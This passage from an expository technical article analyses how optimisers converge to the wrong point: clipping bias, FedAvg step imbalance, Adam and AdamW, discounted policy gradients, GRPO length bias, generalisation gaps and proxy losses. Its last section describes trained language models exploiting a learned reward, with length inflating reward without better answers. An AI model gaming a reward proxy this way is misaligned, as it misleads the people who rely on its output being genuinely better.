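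More generally, the bias is at most the share of clipped steps times the average length that clipping removes from them. In the first phase of the K2-Horizon run, 1.5 per cent of the steps were clipped, so if clipping removed an average length of 1 from them, the bias would be at most 0.015.

### Clients that take different numbers of steps

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round of federated averaging (FedAvg), every client starts from the shared model and takes some SGD steps on its own data. A server then averages the resulting models.

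Suppose two clients have the losses x²/2 and (x − 1)²/2. Their average is lowest at x = 0.5. The first client takes one step per round and the second takes nine, perhaps because its processor is faster. With a small step size η, the first client moves x by about −ηx and the second by about 9η(1 − x). These changes cancel at x = 0.9, where the gradient of the average loss is 0.4. With η = 0.01, the exact fixed point is 0.896.

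Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that FedAvg on quadratic losses of this kind converges to the minimiser of a different objective, which weights each client by its number of steps. In the example, this objective is 0.1 · x²/2 + 0.9 · (x − 1)²/2.

For smooth non-convex losses, they prove that the gradient of the reweighted objective tends to zero. But their bound on the smallest squared gradient of the intended objective contains the term 2χ²κ², which does not vanish. χ² measures how far the actual weights are from the intended ones, and κ² measures how much the clients' gradients differ. In the example, χ² is 1.78 and κ² is 0.25, so the term is 0.89, while the actual squared gradient is 0.16. The term is zero if the weights match or all clients have the same loss.

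The FedNova correction divides each client's total change by its number of steps before averaging. This moves the fixed point in the example to 0.49 for η = 0.01, and to 0.5 as η approaches 0.

Wang and colleagues tested FedNova with an image network on CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 16 clients that took between 16 and 408 steps per round. After 100 rounds, FedNova raised test accuracy from 60.7 to 66.3 per cent with plain SGD, and from 65.3 to 73.3 per cent with momentum. When the clients also used a variance-reduction method that corrects for differences between their gradients, accuracy was 74.7 per cent with or without FedNova.

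### Adam's average update

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t m_t/(√v_t + ε)

The numbers β₁ and β₂, which are unrelated to the bias bound β, determine how slowly old gradients lose weight in the averages. Common values are 0.9 and 0.999. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

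A large gradient also increases v_t, so Adam divides large gradients by more than small ones. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) shows that this can reverse the direction of training. In its example, x lies between −1 and 1, and the loss cycles through Cx, −x and −x, with C above 2. The average slope is positive, so the best point is −1.

With C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, once v_t has settled into a cycle, the three steps move x by −1.05η, 0.76η and 0.97η. Plain gradient descent would move x left by η per cycle, but Adam moves it right by 0.68η and ends at 1, the worst point in the interval. Shrinking the step size like 1/√t does not prevent this.

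Kingma and Ba, who invented Adam, published a proof that it converges. Reddi and colleagues showed that the proof wrongly assumes that the effective step size η_t/√v_t never increases. Their variant, AMSGrad, enforces this by using the largest v_t so far. Phuong and Phong (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a gap in the proof for AMSGrad too and repaired it. The repaired proof is for convex losses. Ziyin and colleagues show that AMSGrad can converge to a local maximum on a simple non-convex loss.

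Reddi and colleagues also prove that Adam can fail for every fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, even when the losses arrive in random order. But for β₂ = 0.999, their construction needs an occasional slope on the order of 1,000. Heilman and Mohanty use the cycle of three losses and prove that for any β₁ and β₂ below 1, Adam goes to the wrong end if C is close enough to 2. The result extends to AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser.

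The failure is tiny in the paper's example at the usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The paper's formula for the drift gives the wrong sign only if C is between 2 and about 2.00005. In that range, ending at 1 instead of −1 raises the average loss per step by at most 0.000035.

In all of these examples, the losses depend on β₁ and β₂. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, object that practitioners instead tune these two numbers for a given problem. For a fixed problem with n batches, they prove that Adam's smallest expected gradient norm tends to zero if β₂ is large enough, β₁ < √β₂, and the squared norms of the batch gradients add up to at most a fixed multiple of the full gradient's squared norm. This last condition forces the batch gradients to vanish wherever the full gradient does. If some batch gradients remain where the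 full gradient is zero, Adam is only guaranteed to get near a stationary point, even with shrinking steps. The remaining error depends on β₂ and vanishes as β₂ tends to 1.

The theorem is reassuring in principle, but it applies only when 1 − β₂ is of order 1/n⁵ or less, where n is the number of batches. With 1,000 batches that is around 10⁻¹⁵, far below the usual 10⁻³. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this threshold is tight, and in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, large values of β₂ worked well with almost any β₁. They also prove that Adam can diverge to infinity if β₂ is too small.

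*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple problem in which the loss is the squared distance between x and a random data point that takes one of two distinct values. It proves that, for β₁ < √β₂ and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, Adam converges to the minimiser for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric, which here means that the two values are equally likely. As with clipping, errors on the two sides of the minimiser cancel only if the data are symmetric.

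If Adam converges on asymmetric data, its limit is a point where its average update is zero. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) introduced the name "Adam vector field" for this average update, computed with x held fixed. For the data in the clipping example, with a batch size of 1 and the usual β₁ and β₂, a first-order approximation of the field is zero at about x = 0.996, where the true gradient is about −0.004.

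For strongly convex losses, Dereich and colleagues bound the extra error from Adam's bias by a constant times (1 − β₂)/M, where M is the batch size, assuming that the run stays bounded and M is large enough. The usual error from noise is of order √η, where η is the step size. Ignoring constants, for M = 32 and β₂ = 0.95, the extra error exceeds the usual error only when η is below about 1/400,000, so Adam's bias is often too small to notice. The bias also depends on the noise. According to *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026), when the gradients are exact, Adam can converge to a point where the gradient is zero.

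### The constraint hidden in AdamW

AdamW adds weight decay to Adam by multiplying every weight by 1 − λη at each step. With plain gradient descent, this would be equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖x‖² to the loss, but with Adam it isn't, because Adam would divide the penalty's gradient by √v_t.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, identify the objective when the gradients are exact. Suppose that β₁ ≤ β₂ and that the step sizes never increase and have an infinite sum. If AdamW converges, its limit satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for minimising the original loss with no weight exceeding 1/λ in absolute value. If the loss is convex, the limit is the constrained minimiser.

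If the gradient for a weight settles at a nonzero value, m_t/√v_t tends to 1 or −1. The shrinkage λx can balance this only when the weight is at 1/λ or −1/λ, so a weight that settles anywhere else must have a zero gradient.

The one-weight logistic example shows how this differs from a penalty. For λ = 0.1, the value used for Llama 2, the limits are as follows.

| Training data | Minimiser of the original loss | With the penalty λw²/2 | Limit of AdamW, if it converges |
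|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | none | 1.6 | 10 |
| One label in ten flipped | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

With separable data, AdamW stops at the edge of the allowed interval, where the original loss still has a slope of −0.000045. With the flipped labels, the minimiser lies inside the interval, and the penalty moves it but AdamW does not.

This result does not carry over directly to noisy gradients. If the noise has standard deviation s, much larger than the gradient, then √v_t is about s and the average update is roughly the gradient divided by s. This update balances the shrinkage from the decay when the gradient has size λs|x|. The decay therefore acts much like a penalty of strength λs, and the gradient of the original loss is not zero where the two balance.

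### A policy gradient that is not a gradient

In reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions and receives rewards. Training adjusts the parameters of its policy, the rule that gives each action's probability. A common objective is the expected discounted reward, which multiplies a reward received after t steps by γ^t for some γ below 1. The gradient of this objective also multiplies the contribution of the action at step t by γ^t. Most implementations leave out this second factor but still discount the rewards that follow each action.

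Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting average update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the program starts in state 1. Action 1 leads to state 2, and action 2 ends the episode. In state 2, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns nothing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of choosing action 1 in the two states, each the sigmoid of its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂. The expected discounted reward is γp₁p₂, and its gradient is

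(γp₁(1 − p₁)p₂, γp₁p₂(1 − p₂)).

The usual update leaves out the γ in the second component, because that action comes one step later:

(γp₁(1 − p₁)p₂, p₁p₂(1 − p₂)).

If this update were the gradient of a function, the derivative of its first component with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of its second with respect to θ₁, since the order of differentiation does not matter. But the former is γp₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂) and the latter is p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂). They differ for every γ below 1, so a theorem about gradient descent on a fixed objective doesn't apply to this update.

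Both versions increase the reward in this example, but in another the usual update leads to the policy with the lowest possible reward, with or without discounting. A single parameter sets the probability p of action 1 in every state, and γ is 0. In the first state, action 1 earns 2 more than action 2. In the second state, it earns 4 less immediately but 196 more by the end of the episode. With γ = 0, the correct gradient counts only the first state and is 2p(1 − p), which increases p. The usual update adds −4p(1 − p) for the second state, making the total −2p(1 − p), so both p and the update tend to zero.

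Setting γ to 0 is extreme. With γ = 0.99, the two derivatives in the two-state example differ by only 1 per cent. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted reward, which it matches when γ is 1. Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind eight popular algorithms and found that only one acknowledged leaving out the factor.

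### Answer length in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a method for training language models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers. For each question, the model generates a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result to make that answer's tokens more or less likely. It also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length in tokens.

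*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that both divisions bias the training. Suppose that half of the answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, each token gets a weight of 0.005 in a correct answer of 100 tokens and 0.0005 in one of 1,000 tokens. For wrong answers of the same lengths, the weights are −0.005 and −0.0005. GRPO therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones, although the reward does not depend on length. The paper suggests that this may partly explain why answers tend to lengthen during training, and finds the same length bias in open-source versions of PPO, an older method.

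Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight of each question. If the model answers a question correctly with probability q, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 at q = 0.5 and about 0.1 at q = 0.01 or 0.99. Very hard and very easy questions get about five times the weight of questions the model answers correctly half the time. In large groups, and ignoring the length bias, the average update follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √q, averaged over questions, instead of the gradient of the average success rate.

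The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions, but this does not necessarily change how well training works. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training only on correct answers with training only on wrong ones. It also checks whether the length bias could explain the difference, and finds the same performance trends with the corrected method. Another variant, DAPO, gives every token in the batch equal weight. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls such fixes heuristic and proposes learning the weights.

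### Training loss and expected loss

Even an unbiased method may follow the gradient of the wrong loss. If training passes over a fixed data set many times, its gradient estimates are unbiased for the training loss F_S, but the designer usually wants a low expected loss F on new data. By the triangle inequality,

‖∇F(x)‖ ≤ ‖∇F_S(x)‖ + ‖∇F(x) − ∇F_S(x)‖.

Training can make the first term on the right small. The second depends on the data. At a point x chosen before seeing the data, it typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. But training uses the data to choose x, so we need a bound that holds for all the points training might reach, called a uniform convergence bound for gradients.

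For example, the second term is the same at every x for the loss ‖x − z‖²/2, where z has d independent coordinates of variance 1. The two gradients differ by the distance between the sample mean of z and its true mean, typically about √(d/n). With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, that is 0.1. At the minimiser of the training loss, the training gradient is zero, but the gradient of the expected loss is still about 0.1. Training for longer does not reduce this gradient, but using a million examples would reduce it to about 0.01.

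*Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization* (2018) bounds the difference between the gradients of the training loss and the expected loss for some non-convex problems. It also shows that the expected loss satisfies conditions similar to PL in generalised linear models and robust regression. If the training gradient has norm 0.01, the two gradients differ by at most 0.1, and the expected loss satisfies PL with μ = 0.1, then the expected loss is within 0.11²/0.2 ≈ 0.06 of its minimum. *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning* (2021) derives similar bounds for losses that compare pairs of examples, and sharper ones under PL.

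For non-smooth losses, the 2018 paper proves that any bound on the deviation must depend on the number of parameters in the worst case, though an additional margin assumption can remove this dependence. The training gradient can also vanish when a network has poor accuracy on new data, as it did for the networks from which Damian and colleagues started their label-noise experiments.

Training that uses each example only once avoids this problem because its gradient estimates are unbiased for the expected loss. However, the number of examples then limits the number of steps.

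### When the loss stands in for something else

Designers often care about a quantity that training cannot optimise directly, such as how helpful an answer is, so training uses a proxy P in place of the intended objective U. A zero gradient of P at a point x* does not constrain ∇U there. For any vector v, the objective U(x) = P(x) + v·(x − x*) has gradient v at x*, but training on P alone is the same for every v.

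A learned reward is a common proxy for the intended objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Suppose that x measures an answer's length, its true quality is x − x²/2, and the reward model has learned x − x²/20. For x between 0 and 0.5, the two differ by less than 0.12, so the reward model looks accurate if the judged answers fall in this range. But the learned reward is highest at x = 10, where its gradient is zero and the true quality is −40. The example is artificial, but *λ-GRPO* cites a 2024 finding that much of the gain in reward from RLHF comes from longer answers rather than better ones.

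The bound becomes useful again under an assumption that relates U to P. If their gradients differ by at most β everywhere, then ‖∇U(x)‖ ≤ ‖∇P(x)‖ + β, just as with a biased estimate. If instead their values differ by at most δ everywhere, then U at a minimiser of P is within 2δ of its lowest value. Close values alone do not limit the gradient of U, because U could have small, steep ripples. If both functions are also L-smooth, their gradients differ by at most 2√(Lδ), which is 0.2 for L = 1 and δ = 0.01. The reward model in the example satisfies none of these conditions, because it is accurate only for short answers.

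For some proxies, a small loss provably limits the error on the intended objective. A binary classifier has a logistic loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every example it misclassifies, so an average loss of 0.001 means that it misclassifies at most about 0.14 per cent of the examples. A small gradient does not give this guarantee, because the loss can still be large where the gradient is small.
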